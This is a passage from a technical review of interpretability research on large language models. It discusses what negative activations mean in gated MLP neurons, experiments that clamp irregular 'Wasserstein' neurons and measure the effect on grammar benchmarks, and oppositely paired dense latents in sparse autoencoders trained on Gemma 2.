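The clearest link to "again" is in the last row, where both readings are negative. A tool that ranked texts by activation would miss these cases, because the strongest positive activations are more than twice as large and have no visible theme. Gerstner and Schütze had already described this neuron in their study of the 12 models, where the same "again" texts have weak negative activations. The two accounts agree because the later one reverses the signs of both the up and output vectors, a symmetry that leaves the neuron's output unchanged.

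They suggest that the neuron suppresses "again" on texts that continue with the similar words "instead" or "meanwhile". If so, its two interpretable combinations serve the same purpose, raising "again" where it fits and lowering it where a competitor fits. Their guess about the strong activations without a pattern is similar to the toy model. The stream has more concepts than dimensions, so unrelated concepts may sometimes add up to something near "minus again", and the neuron would then cancel that unwarranted component.

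None of this involved changing the neuron. Gerstner and Schütze claim to be the first to show that negative values of SiLU can play a crucial role, but a pattern in the texts shows only that the values carry information. An activation of 1.58 might matter a lot for "again" or hardly at all. Finding out would require an intervention, like those other researchers have used to study negative pre-activations and grammar.

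### The neuron that adds "John"

The "John" neuron, number 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has its strong side on the negative side. Shone and Dunlap report that only its negative activations occur with the gate open. An open gate therefore always comes with a negative $u$, so the neuron adds a positive multiple of $-w$, the direction that raises "John". For instance, with $g = 2$ and $u = -5$, the activation is $1.76 \times (-5) = -8.8$, and the neuron adds 8.8 times $-w$.

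A positive activation of this neuron can only come from a closed gate and a negative $u$, so it can't be larger than $0.28\,|u|$ and would push "John" down only slightly. The neuron's one strong pole is negative. Reversing the signs of its up and output vectors would give a neuron with the same effect that adds "John" with positive activations, so the minus sign in front of "John" doesn't make John the opposite of anything.

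This example also shows how a description can miss what a neuron does. Any method that picks out the neuron's highest activations would select only closed-gate texts, in which it does very little. Looking at the lowest activations would help, but a description of those texts might still seem incoherent, since password crackers and Gospels have little in common except the name that the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap argue for describing neurons by what they contribute as well as by what activates them, and they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. So "adds John" is a fairly stable description of $-w$ and doesn't depend on the details of layer 28.

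### One job per pole

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the poles (not neurons) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 percent are not yet understood. By contrast, in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied earlier, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

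Counting poles instead of neurons doesn't explain that difference, because the older model used ReLU and its neurons had no negative pole to count separately. But counting poles does limit what the 90 percent can show. A neuron that detects ships at one end and Korean text at the other would count as two successes, because each pole responds mainly to one thing, yet it is exactly the toy model's antipodal pair. A network made entirely of such neurons would score 100 percent. Cammarata's figure is therefore evidence against messier mixtures within a pole, but not against this simplest kind of packing.

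If 90 percent of poles have a single main function, between 10 and 20 percent of neurons have at least one pole without one. The share is 20 percent if no neuron has two such poles, and 10 percent if they always occur in pairs.

Cammarata acknowledges that the number is tentative. It comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as a single thing and how weak an activation one considers. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Among the strong activations that Cammarata examined more closely, in relatively small samples, the share without arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97 percent. Some apparent extra functions came from the labeling tool, which used only the text before a token. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions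 until he noticed that the next word was often "boat".

### Tests of neuron descriptions

Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons can be used to make predictions. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer's MLP is divided into many smaller blocks of neurons (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into modes, or distinct uses. Most neurons had one mode, or one whose effects far outweighed the rest. They also found exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and they say that some neurons do have several unrelated uses.

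AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which Tigges and colleagues tested. A judge model given only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly lenient, because "fires on ships" would be enough to separate shipping news from random web pages even if the neuron detected only sunken ships. The agents also wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is harder to do with a vague description.

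The simulation test provides further evidence about signs. The researchers removed a neuron, measured the damage, and then put back activations that a model had predicted token by token from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the maximum damage the procedure could have repaired. A prediction with the wrong sign would have made the damage worse. If the true activation is −5, removing the neuron leaves an error of 5, and replacing it with +5 leaves an error of 10. Repairing most of the damage therefore requires predicting the right sign most of the time, at least for strong activations.

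The importance of weak activations is less settled. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest activations and set the rest to zero, they necessarily discarded most of those with a closed gate. To exceed a cutoff of 1, for example, a closed-gate activation needs an up reading of at least 3.6 in size, even at the best possible gate value. The loss rose little, but average loss can hide damage to particular abilities. Under the heading "Restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", the paper discusses activations whose gate and up readings are both negative, the same combination that raised "again" in OLMo. These activations are small and positive, and their separate treatment suggests that strength isn't a complete guide to importance. Two descriptions per neuron, one for each sign, may also be too few, since a positive activation can have a different cause when both readings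 are negative than when the gate is open.

### Are the two poles related?

A neuron's positive and negative activations share a vector by construction, but whether their meanings are related has to be checked for each neuron, and the published cases differ.

The best example of related poles is a neuron in layer 30 of OLMo-7B that concerns the word "when". According to Gerstner and Schütze, its gate opens if the model isn't already predicting "when". If the model is predicting other time-related words, the activation is negative and makes "when" more likely. If those words are also absent from the prediction, the activation is positive and makes "when" even less likely. The sign therefore depends on whether the context calls for an expression of time. But the two signs represent the presence and absence of a property, not opposites like hot and cold.

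In the "again" neuron, one strong pole contains competitors of "again" and the other has no recognisable theme. The "John" neuron has only one strong pole, so there is no second one to compare it with. Similarly, in many of the neurons Gerstner and Schütze examined by hand, the largest activation of one sign was far larger than the largest of the other, and often easier to interpret. They had picked neurons in the last layers that they expected to be interpretable, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

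A clear theme at each end of a neuron's range is not enough to show that both ends affect its output. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines an ungated neuron in a small model of children's-style stories, where most of the model's weights are zero. The neuron's highest pre-activations, between 3.5 and 3.9, fall on verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". Its lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, fall mostly on "is" and "are". Both themes are clear, and they are arguably related, since all of these words are verbs. But this neuron uses GELU, which turns −7 into a number too small to matter. The typical pre-activation is −2.0, which GELU turns into −0.05, so the neuron's output is near zero for ordinary words and only slightly nearer for "is". In a gated neuron, an up reading of −7 with an open gate would have a large effect.

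The toy model gives no strong reason to expect the two poles to be related. If two features rarely occur together, a neuron can represent one with each sign with little interference, whatever the features mean. In the toy model, separate outputs respond to the two signs, so each feature can have any effect. A gated neuron, by contrast, can only add $w$ or $-w$, so subtracting $w$ must be useful for the second feature. This isn't a severe restriction, because later neurons and the output vocabulary can respond to $-w$ in ways unrelated to $w$. But it does favor pairs like the two ends of the "when" neuron, where the model should make a word more likely in one context and less likely in another.

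To test directly whether a neuron's two poles are related, researchers could take neurons with two strong poles, describe each pole separately, and ask judges to match each positive description with the negative description from the same neuron. The wrong choices should come from neurons in the same layer whose gates open on similar texts, since otherwise judges could succeed just by recognising the shared gate. If judges did much better than chance, the poles would be related. The *Neuron Persona Library*, which pushes each neuron in both directions, could be used for a similar comparison of effects. An estimate that scores each pole separately, like Cammarata's, can't show whether the poles are related, however accurate it is.

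### What the 23-model reply disputes

The reply from inneratom-ai bears on a different claim, that a model relies on only a few of its neurons at a time. The study covered 17 dense models, in which every token passes through every neuron, and six mixtures of experts, with sizes from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For the same 2.9 percent rise in loss, larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

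| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The reply also finds that the original model is less sparse than the headline figure suggests. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen, or 7.8 percent, but they kept every neuron in another expert that is always on. If that expert's neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all active neurons together lowers this to 12 percent.

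Expert neurons in a mixture-of-experts model seem to respond to few distinct tokens, but they only receive the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from how the tokens are grouped. No one has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it. Routing can't explain Cammarata's estimate, since Qwen3-32B is a dense model without a router.

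The reply ranks neurons by the strength of their activations, which treats −5 and +5 alike, so it doesn't test what either sign means. It affects the estimate of one job per pole only indirectly. If a large model needs 286,000 neurons per token, an explanation of its output has to include many activations far from the extremes. Cammarata finds that these activations have looser associations, and Tigges and colleagues find that descriptions of them are less precise. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test the 90 percent figure itself.

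## Negative pre-activations and grammar

Even small negative values can affect how well a language model handles grammar. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) removed the negative pre-activations of about 1 percent of the neurons in three models. Two of the models then fell almost to the level of guessing on one test of grammar.

In a gated neuron, the pre-activation is the gate reading $g$, so this intervention removes whatever the neuron adds while its gate is closed. That isn't the same as removing its negative activations. It would leave the "John" neuron's strong negative activations unchanged but remove the weak positive ones that raise "again" in OLMo.

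### Neurons that pull similar inputs apart

The pre-activations of most neurons roughly follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, found a small group of neurons in every MLP whose pre-activations don't. To measure the departure, they rescaled each neuron's pre-activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed the Wasserstein distance to a standard normal distribution:

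$$W = \int_0^1 \big|F^{-1}(q) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\big|\, dq$$

Here $F^{-1}(q)$ is the value below which a fraction $q$ of the neuron's rescaled pre-activations lie, and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the corresponding value for the normal distribution. The distance is the average gap between matching percentiles. One typical neuron in Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.050, and an irregular one had 0.524. For comparison, a neuron that produced only two values, equally often, would have a distance of about 0.54. Sawmya and colleagues call the neurons with the highest distances Wasserstein neurons.

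These neurons also tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. A second measure, mapping difficulty, captures this directly. For many pairs of inputs, it divides the difference between the neuron's two pre-activations by the distance between the two input vectors, after scaling both, and averages the ratios. A neuron with input weights $w$ can separate similar inputs because

$$z_i - z_j = w \cdot (x_i - x_j)$$

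Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so a difference that lies exactly along $w$ changes the pre-activation about 64 times as much as a random difference of the same length.

The two measures pick out mostly the same neurons. Kong and colleagues compared the top 1 percent of neurons by each measure in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Of the neurons in at least one of these groups, 67 to 83 percent were in both.

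Neither measure depends on where zero lies, so a Wasserstein neuron's distribution needn't be irregular below zero. But Kong and colleagues noticed that in models with GELU or SiLU, the irregularities are concentrated below zero. In an example from Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, the distribution has several peaks on the negative side. In examples from OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, the main peak is fairly regular and the milder irregularities are on the positive side.

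### Small differences below zero

If two pre-activations differ by a small amount $\delta$, the outputs of the activation function differ by roughly its slope times $\delta$. Below zero, ReLU's slope of 0 erases the difference. For SiLU, with $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the slope is

$$\text{SiLU}'(z) = s(z)\big(1 + z\,(1 - s(z))\big)$$

The slope of SiLU is 0.26 at −0.5, 0.07 at −1 and −0.09 at −2. SiLU maps gate pre-activations of −0.2 and −1 to −0.09 and −0.27. If the up projection's output is 5, the neuron's activations are −0.45 and −1.34, a difference that later layers can use.

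The activation function can remove differences between negative pre-activations. SiLU maps both −0.5 and −2.5 to about −0.19, and GELU maps inputs far below zero to almost zero, including the lowest pre-activations of the speech-verb neuron in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. A large difference before the activation function is therefore not evidence that the model uses that difference.

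### The clamping experiment

Kong and colleagues tested for use by intervening in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base:

1. They ran Wikipedia text through each model and ranked the neurons in every layer by Wasserstein distance.
2. In the top 1 percent of each layer, they replaced every negative pre-activation with zero, $z' = \max(z, 0)$. In Llama, this affected about 143 of the 14,336 neurons per layer.
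3. As a first control, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons, in ten separate draws.
4. As a second control, they did it to the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances, and increased the number until the model's perplexity had risen as much as in step 2.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 6.5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.5 equally likely tokens. The second control matters because an intervention that did little damage overall would also do little damage to grammar. Matching the damage took far more neurons, at 40 percent of each layer in Llama, 50 percent in Mistral and 20 percent in Qwen. When Kong and colleagues clamped more of the Wasserstein neurons, perplexity doubled at 2 percent in Llama and Mistral and at 5 percent in Qwen.

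They measured grammar with two collections of sentence pairs that differ minimally, such as "the cats near the door sleep" and "the cats near the door sleeps". A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs in 13 broad categories. TSE has about 350,000 pairs but covers only three phenomena: agreement between subject and verb, reflexives such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that need a negative context. Eight other benchmarks test science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a plain average for the eight:

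| Model | Test | Unchanged | Wasserstein neurons clamped | Perplexity-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| | Eight others | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| | Eight others | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
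| | Eight others | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

Clamping random neurons changed the grammar scores by at most 0.3 points.

The clamp severely reduced TSE scores in Llama and Mistral, but BLiMP scores fell much less. Llama lost 85 percent of its advantage over guessing on TSE and only 12 percent on BLiMP. "Grammar" may therefore be too broad a name for what the clamp disrupts. The three phenomena in TSE may depend on these neurons much more than most of the phenomena in BLiMP do.

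The result is also surprising because loss rose by only 2.9 percent when Tigges and colleagues zeroed most of their model's activations, whereas doubling a perplexity of 6.5 raises loss by 37 percent. The two experiments used different models and different interventions. Tigges and colleagues kept any activation that was strong enough, but the clamp removes everything a chosen neuron adds while its gate is closed, including the larger values that occur when the up reading is extreme.

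### What the double dissociation establishes

Kong and colleagues describe their results as a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. An example is when damage to one part of the brain impairs speech but not vision, and damage to another part impairs vision but not speech. The first result alone could mean that speech is more fragile and any damage would affect it first, but the second result rules out that explanation.

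Llama and Mistral fit this pattern well. Clamping the Wasserstein neurons harmed grammar most. The matched control barely affected grammar, but it did more harm than clamping the Wasserstein neurons on seven of the eight other benchmarks, all except TruthfulQA. So a perplexity increase of this size doesn't by itself explain the drop on TSE.

Qwen doesn't show a clear double dissociation. Clamping the Wasserstein neurons lowered its grammar scores more than the control did, but it also lowered its average on the other benchmarks more, by 2.0 points compared with 1.7. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the selectivity varies between models. The pattern is clear in their averages over all three models, but those averages mostly reflect Llama and Mistral.

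Even in Llama, the Wasserstein neurons aren't only for grammar, since clamping them lowered scores on the other benchmarks by 3.9 points. Sawmya and colleagues had already found that removing most of the weights of the top 3 percent in Llama-3-8B badly hurt general and mathematical reasoning. That intervention affected both signs of the pre-activation and covered every linear layer of the MLPs, so it doesn't contradict the later result, but it suggests that these neurons have other uses.

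The dissociation also compares two groups of neurons, not the two signs of one group. Showing that the negative side is special for grammar would require clamping the positive side of the same neurons and running the same tests. Kong and colleagues did zero the positive side, which raised perplexity more than zeroing the negative side, but they didn't report grammar scores for that test, so the positive side may be as important for grammar, or more so.

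The claim that the effect is specific to grammar came late in the project. *Input differentiation via negative computation*, a 2025 workshop paper by Kong, Ning and Shavit, had linked the negative values to "syntactic and structural tokens", but its abstract reports only that constraining these values degrades performance in general. The abstract of the later paper, *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, compares grammar with other abilities.

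### Which words the neurons separate

To see what individual neurons distinguish, Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens with similar input vectors but very different pre-activations. In the second layer of Pythia 1.4B, many neurons made a recognizable distinction. One separated "and" from various other tokens, another separated prepositions from determiners such as "the", and others singled out punctuation, numerals or past-tense verbs. For one neuron they examined closely, both tokens had negative pre-activations in eight of the ten most separated pairs.

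In every layer of Pythia except the first, at least 30 percent of the most separated pairs had two negative values. The share was highest in layer 2. Pairs with two positive values were rare. In Llama, most of the separated pairs had one positive and one negative value, though pairs with two negative values were more common in early layers than in later ones.

The early layers of Llama were also where clamping harmed grammar most, and the damage from separate groups of layers accumulated with depth. Clamping did more damage in layers with more pairs in which both values were negative, but Kong and colleagues warn that the method may produce this correlation. Clamping turns −0.5 and −1.5 into two zeros, which erases the difference between them, whereas 2 and −0.5 become 2 and 0, which are still far apart.

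The link between these pairs and the grammar scores is indirect, because they involve different abilities and a model could lose one while keeping the other. When Kong and colleagues compared the Wasserstein clamp with the matched control in Llama, the extra loss was on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles, rather than on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. That loss measures how well the model predicts a determiner, for example, as the next token, while the pairs concern how a neuron responds to a determiner already in the text.

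Training provides further evidence linking the neurons to grammar. In the Pythia models, Wasserstein neurons became distinct within about 50 billion tokens, and their average Wasserstein distance rose along with accuracy on TSE. This alone is weak evidence, because many things improve together early in training. Kong and colleagues therefore clamped the same 5 percent of neurons at successive checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B. The clamp harmed grammar more at checkpoints where the neurons' distributions were more irregular. The harm from the two controls showed little or no such relation.

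### Whether clamping produces abnormal activations

Zero may be an unusual output for a neuron whose gate is nearly always closed, even though a gate passes through zero whenever it opens or closes. Suppose a neuron's gate usually outputs between −0.1 and −0.25, and later layers have adapted to an average of −0.18. Setting the output to zero removes the differences between inputs, but it also shifts the average by 0.18. The clamp affects 143 neurons in each of 32 layers, so the combined shifts could move the residual stream to values it never takes in normal use. That alone might make the model fail, even if the differences between inputs carried no information.

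The controls rule out the simplest version of this objection, that abnormal activations in general cause the loss of grammar. In Llama, the matched control clamps 40 times as many neurons and raises perplexity by the same amount, but leaves grammar intact. The loss could still come from a shift in the particular directions that Wasserstein neurons write to.

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues kept the size of each negative SiLU output but reversed its sign, so that −0.2 became +0.2. With 2 percent of neurons altered, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2277, more than when they zeroed the neurons' positive side. They conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. But reversing −0.2 changes the output by 0.4, twice as much as zeroing it, and also shifts the average twice as far. One would expect a larger change to do more damage to any value the model relies on, so the experiment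 doesn't show whether the harm came from the reversed sign or from the size of the change.

A better test would replace each negative output with that neuron's average negative output. This would erase the differences between negative inputs while keeping the neuron's average output the same. If TSE accuracy still collapsed, the loss of those differences would be the cause. If it recovered, most of the original damage would have come from shifting the average.

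### Several meanings below zero

Whichever explanation is right, the experiment rules out the "no function" reading for these neurons as a group, since overwriting their negative values changes what the models do. It doesn't support the "meaningful opposite" reading. Prepositions and determiners are two of many word classes, and neither is the opposite of the other. In Pythia, the two words a neuron separates often both have negative pre-activations, so they can't be the two ends of an axis centered on zero.

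In these neurons, the negative side can stand for several things, depending on how negative the value is. If "the" has a pre-activation of −0.5 and "of" has −1.5, recording only the sign would hide the difference. The four readings of a negative value all assume that the negative side stands for one thing. These neurons developed this property in ordinary training, whereas Hewitt trained a steering vector to have four effects at four lengths.

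Llama's pairs, with one word on each side of zero, look more like presence and absence, because the gate opens for one word and closes for the other. But if a closed gate only marked absence, it could output exactly zero, and the clamp would do no harm unless later layers depended on the small negative offset.

Clamping one neuron at a time would test the connection to meaning more directly. If the Pythia neuron that separates prepositions from determiners helps the model tell them apart, clamping it should make the model's predictions after a preposition more like those after a determiner, and should have little effect after a noun.

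## Opposite pairs among frequently active SAE latents

The latents of a standard SAE can't be negative, but two latents can together represent one signed number if their vectors point in opposite directions. In 2024, researchers who trained SAEs on GPT-2 noticed that some of the most frequently active latents had an opposite partner, and they attributed this to a failure of optimisation. This was a reasonable guess, because an SAE is supposed to explain each token with a few latents that are usually off. A latent that is active on a third of all text looks like a defect, and using two latents for one line looks wasteful. Other researchers later added penalties to SAE training to get rid of dense latents, which are active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

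In *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025) found that dense (frequently active) latents typically come in nearly opposite pairs that together reconstruct particular directions of the residual stream. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) then argued in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these directions are a property of the model. They worked mainly with the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In the SAE for layer 25, the model's last layer, roughly a hundred of the 16,384 latents are dense.

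### Two latents for one line

Suppose one latent reads the activation with encoder vector $e$ and writes with decoder vector $d$, while its partner reads with $-e$ and writes with $-d$. Let $p$ be the first latent's pre-activation, and ignore the biases. The partner's pre-activation is then $-p$, and together they contribute

$$\text{ReLU}(p)\,d + \text{ReLU}(-p)\,(-d) = p\,d$$

If the pre-activation is 3, the two latents have activations of 3 and 0, and their combined output is $3d$. If it is −2, the activations are 0 and 2, and the output is $-2d$. In practice each latent also has a threshold, so both stay at zero when the pre-activation is close to zero.

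The two latents are never active on the same token, so their frequencies can add up to at most 100 percent. If one is active on 45 percent of tokens, the other can be active on at most 55 percent. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that most dense latents are also never active on the same token as their partners.

To measure how common such pairs are, Sun and colleagues gave every latent $i$ an antipodality score:

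$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

For each other latent $j$, the score multiplies the cosine between the two encoder vectors by the cosine between the two decoder vectors, and it keeps the largest product. Some made-up cases show why it needs both:

| Relation between two latents | Encoder cosine | Decoder cosine | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite in both | −0.97 | −0.98 | 0.95 |
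| Opposite decoders only | 0.05 | −0.98 | −0.05 |
| Near-duplicates | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.0006 |

Latents with opposite decoders and unrelated encoders write in opposite directions but respond to different things. They could both be active on the same token and cancel, so they aren't two halves of one number. The LessWrong study that found the cooking and baseball latents searched only for opposite decoder vectors, so it can't rule this case out. A score above 0.9 requires both cosines to be larger than 0.9 in size, because no cosine exceeds 1 in size.

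The score is also high for near-duplicates. Sun and colleagues checked for them and found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

The score rose strongly with how often a latent was active. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30 percent of tokens. If the vectors pointed in random directions, a latent's best score would be below 0.01. The same trend appeared at another layer of Gemma, in GPT-2, and in TopK SAEs that Sun and colleagues trained. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token. The Gemma Scope SAEs instead use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

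### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are merely an artifact of SAE training, in which case a new SAE should develop them whatever data it is trained on. Using activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the part of each activation that lay in the subspace spanned by a trained SAE's dense latent vectors, then trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

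The SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original or the control. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* makes the stronger claim that no new ones formed. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, and their number stayed the same after about the first 100,000 steps.

A hundred latents in perfect opposite pairs span only 50 dimensions, because each pair spans one, while a hundred ordinary latents can span 100. The control could therefore delete more dimensions and still leave the dense latents in place, which makes it stricter in that respect. But the dense directions may account for much more of the variation in the activations, and the control didn't match that. The test shows that something in the activations causes dense latents to form, which could be a signal the model uses or just a large fluctuation that the SAE has to reconstruct.

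The test also doesn't show whether the two latents in a pair represent opposites, because deleting a line removes both directions along it. Determining that requires looking at what each latent responds to.

### Position and word class

Some dense latents track where a token is in the text. Sun and colleagues projected the residual stream onto each dense latent's decoder vector for 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They computed the rank correlation between this projection and the token's distance from the last period, the last line break or the beginning of the text. Several latents had correlations above 0.4 in absolute value. One at layer 5 is most active at the beginnings of sentences. Another responds to the beginnings of paragraphs, but not to line breaks inserted in the middle of one.

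They used the projection instead of the latent's activation because they suspected that the direction carries the information even when the latent is below its threshold. Negative values along such a direction are as informative as positive ones. The scale runs from "just after a period" to "far from the last period", with the middle of the sentence in between, so this is about as close to hot and cold as any example from a language model's SAE. The evidence is a correlation, though, and doesn't show that the model uses both ends.

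In a pair at layer 2, one latent is active on words that carry much of a text's meaning, and the other on proper nouns and on function words such as "the" and "in". These two groups of words aren't opposites, and neither are the word classes that Kong and colleagues' neurons separate.

### A pair whose topics change with the text

Some pairs in the middle layers seem to have no fixed meaning. Their latents stay active over long stretches of text, and the active one often changes when the text turns to another topic or entity. Sun and colleagues give these examples:

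| Layer and pair | Text | One latent is active on | Its partner is active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: 7541, 2009 | First | Facts about a casino | The search for a buyer |
| | Second | Healthcare | A press conference |
| 12: 14906, 14599 | First | Descriptions of a game | The teams, winning and losing |
| | Second | Text or numbers about sunrise | Years or locations |
| 13: 15275, 11449 | First | Children's mental health | A podcast |
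| | Second | A restaurant chain's promotions | Financial measures |

A language model described latent 7541 from five examples at a time. Its descriptions were specific when the examples came from the same text (such as trauma in children or the band Greta Van Fleet) and vague when they came from different texts (such as a reference to some specific event). Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers that hold the current topic, and that the model being studied assigns topics to the two signs separately in each text.

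They tested this by steering. For each pair, the procedure was:

1. Give Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and collect the phrases on which each latent was active for at least five tokens in a row.
2. Let the model continue the passage without steering.
3. Let it continue again, after removing the activation's component along the pair's line and adding one latent's direction at twice the strength that the latent had shown in that passage. Repeat with the partner's direction.
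4. Ask another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

They measured success by the share of changes in the judge's verdict that went in the direction of the steering. They steered each passage both ways, so steering with no consistent effect would give a share of about half. The share was 81.5 percent for the layer 13 pair in the table and 76.5 percent for the pair 14906 and 14599.

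The judge then received phrases from other texts. For 7541 and 2009, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 4.3 percent with phrases from the same text to 71.1 percent with phrases from other texts. For the other ten pairs in this comparison, all chosen because they had done well in the steering test, the share rose from between 2 and 6 percent to between 53 and 80 percent.

Part of that gap is expected, because a continuation of an article about a casino will resemble other sentences from that article more than sentences about healthcare, regardless of steering. The high rate of unclear verdicts for other texts is still informative, because it wouldn't occur with an ordinary concept. If a latent stood for sadness, a judge could recognise sad phrases from any text. The changes in verdict are better evidence that the direction has an effect, because both topics come from the same passage.

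Sun and colleagues concede that the pair might instead have a constant meaning too abstract for the judge to recognise. For 7541 and 2009, the contrast could be between an article's subject matter (casino facts, healthcare) and events around it (a sale, a press conference). Texts that discuss the same two topics could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model assigns topics afresh, a topic should sometimes be on the positive side and sometimes on the negative, but if the contrast is constant, a topic should change sides only when its role in the text changes.

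Under the register explanation, the negative side would mean "the other topic in this text", which isn't one of the four readings of a negative value. A researcher who collected the most negative examples from a large corpus would find casinos, podcasts and years, and might conclude that the direction had no function, even though steering along it changes what the model writes about.

### The pair that tracks entropy

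Another pair, latents 13748 and 14325 at layer 25, affects how confident the model is. Sun and colleagues found that the pair's combined activation correlates strongly with the model's output entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

The pair lies along a direction that has hardly any direct effect on which token comes next. The token vectors $\gamma(y)$ have almost no component in some directions, so adding to the residual stream along those directions barely changes any token's score. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the least effect and measured what fraction of each encoder vector lay within the subspace they span. The fraction was below 0.2 for 99.6 percent of latents. Three quarters of the remaining latents were dense, and these made up 40 percent of all the dense latents at that layer.

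Such a direction can still change the probabilities because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length just before it computes the scores. Suppose the part that affects the scores has length 3 and the ignored part is zero. One word might then score 2 higher than another, which gives probabilities of 88 and 12 percent if they are the only candidates. If the ignored part instead has length 4, the total length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so after rescaling, the part that affects the scores is three fifths as long as it would be without the ignored part. The difference in scores shrinks to 1.2, and the probabilities become 77 and 23 percent.

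Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the rescaling factor fixed, so most of it comes from the change in rescaling. Some other latents in the ignored subspace had a negligible effect on entropy, and their function is less clear.

Length depends on the square of the ignored part, so a value of −4 flattens the probabilities exactly as much as +4. If the stream's values along this line centre on zero, both latents in the pair raise entropy. But if the values run from 2 to 6 and the SAE's zero is at 4, one latent raises entropy and its partner lowers it. Such an offset is plausible because dense latents tend to point along the SAE's bias vector. The drop in entropy after removal fits values centred on zero somewhat better. With an offset, removal would raise entropy for some tokens and lower it for others, although an average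 could hide this.

### When the best code needs two latents

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, reports that the pairs disappear in SAEs that keep the latents with the largest absolute values and allow them to be negative, as Zhu and colleagues' AbsTopK does. Dorrell credits this result to Sun and colleagues. It makes sense because a single latent that can be negative can represent both opposite directions.

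Dorrell asked the converse question, whether an SAE without negative latents should always split a dense quantity into exactly two. It isn't obvious that it should. If a quantity is usually small but has a cluster of very high values, a third latent for the cluster might lower the cost. Dorrell solved the problem for the simplest case, where every activation is a single number $x$. The SAE reconstructs it from latents $z_k \geq 0$, each of which points up or down, and minimises the average of

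$$(x - \hat{x})^2 + 2\lambda \sum_k z_k$$

When the penalty $\lambda$ is small, the reconstruction is almost perfect, and the best code has the least total activation. The SAE's bias $b$ is its output when every latent is off. An upward latent covers the distance from $b$ to $x$ when $x$ is above $b$, and a downward latent covers it when $x$ is below $b$. The average activation is then the average of $|x - b|$, which is smallest when $b$ is the median of $x$.

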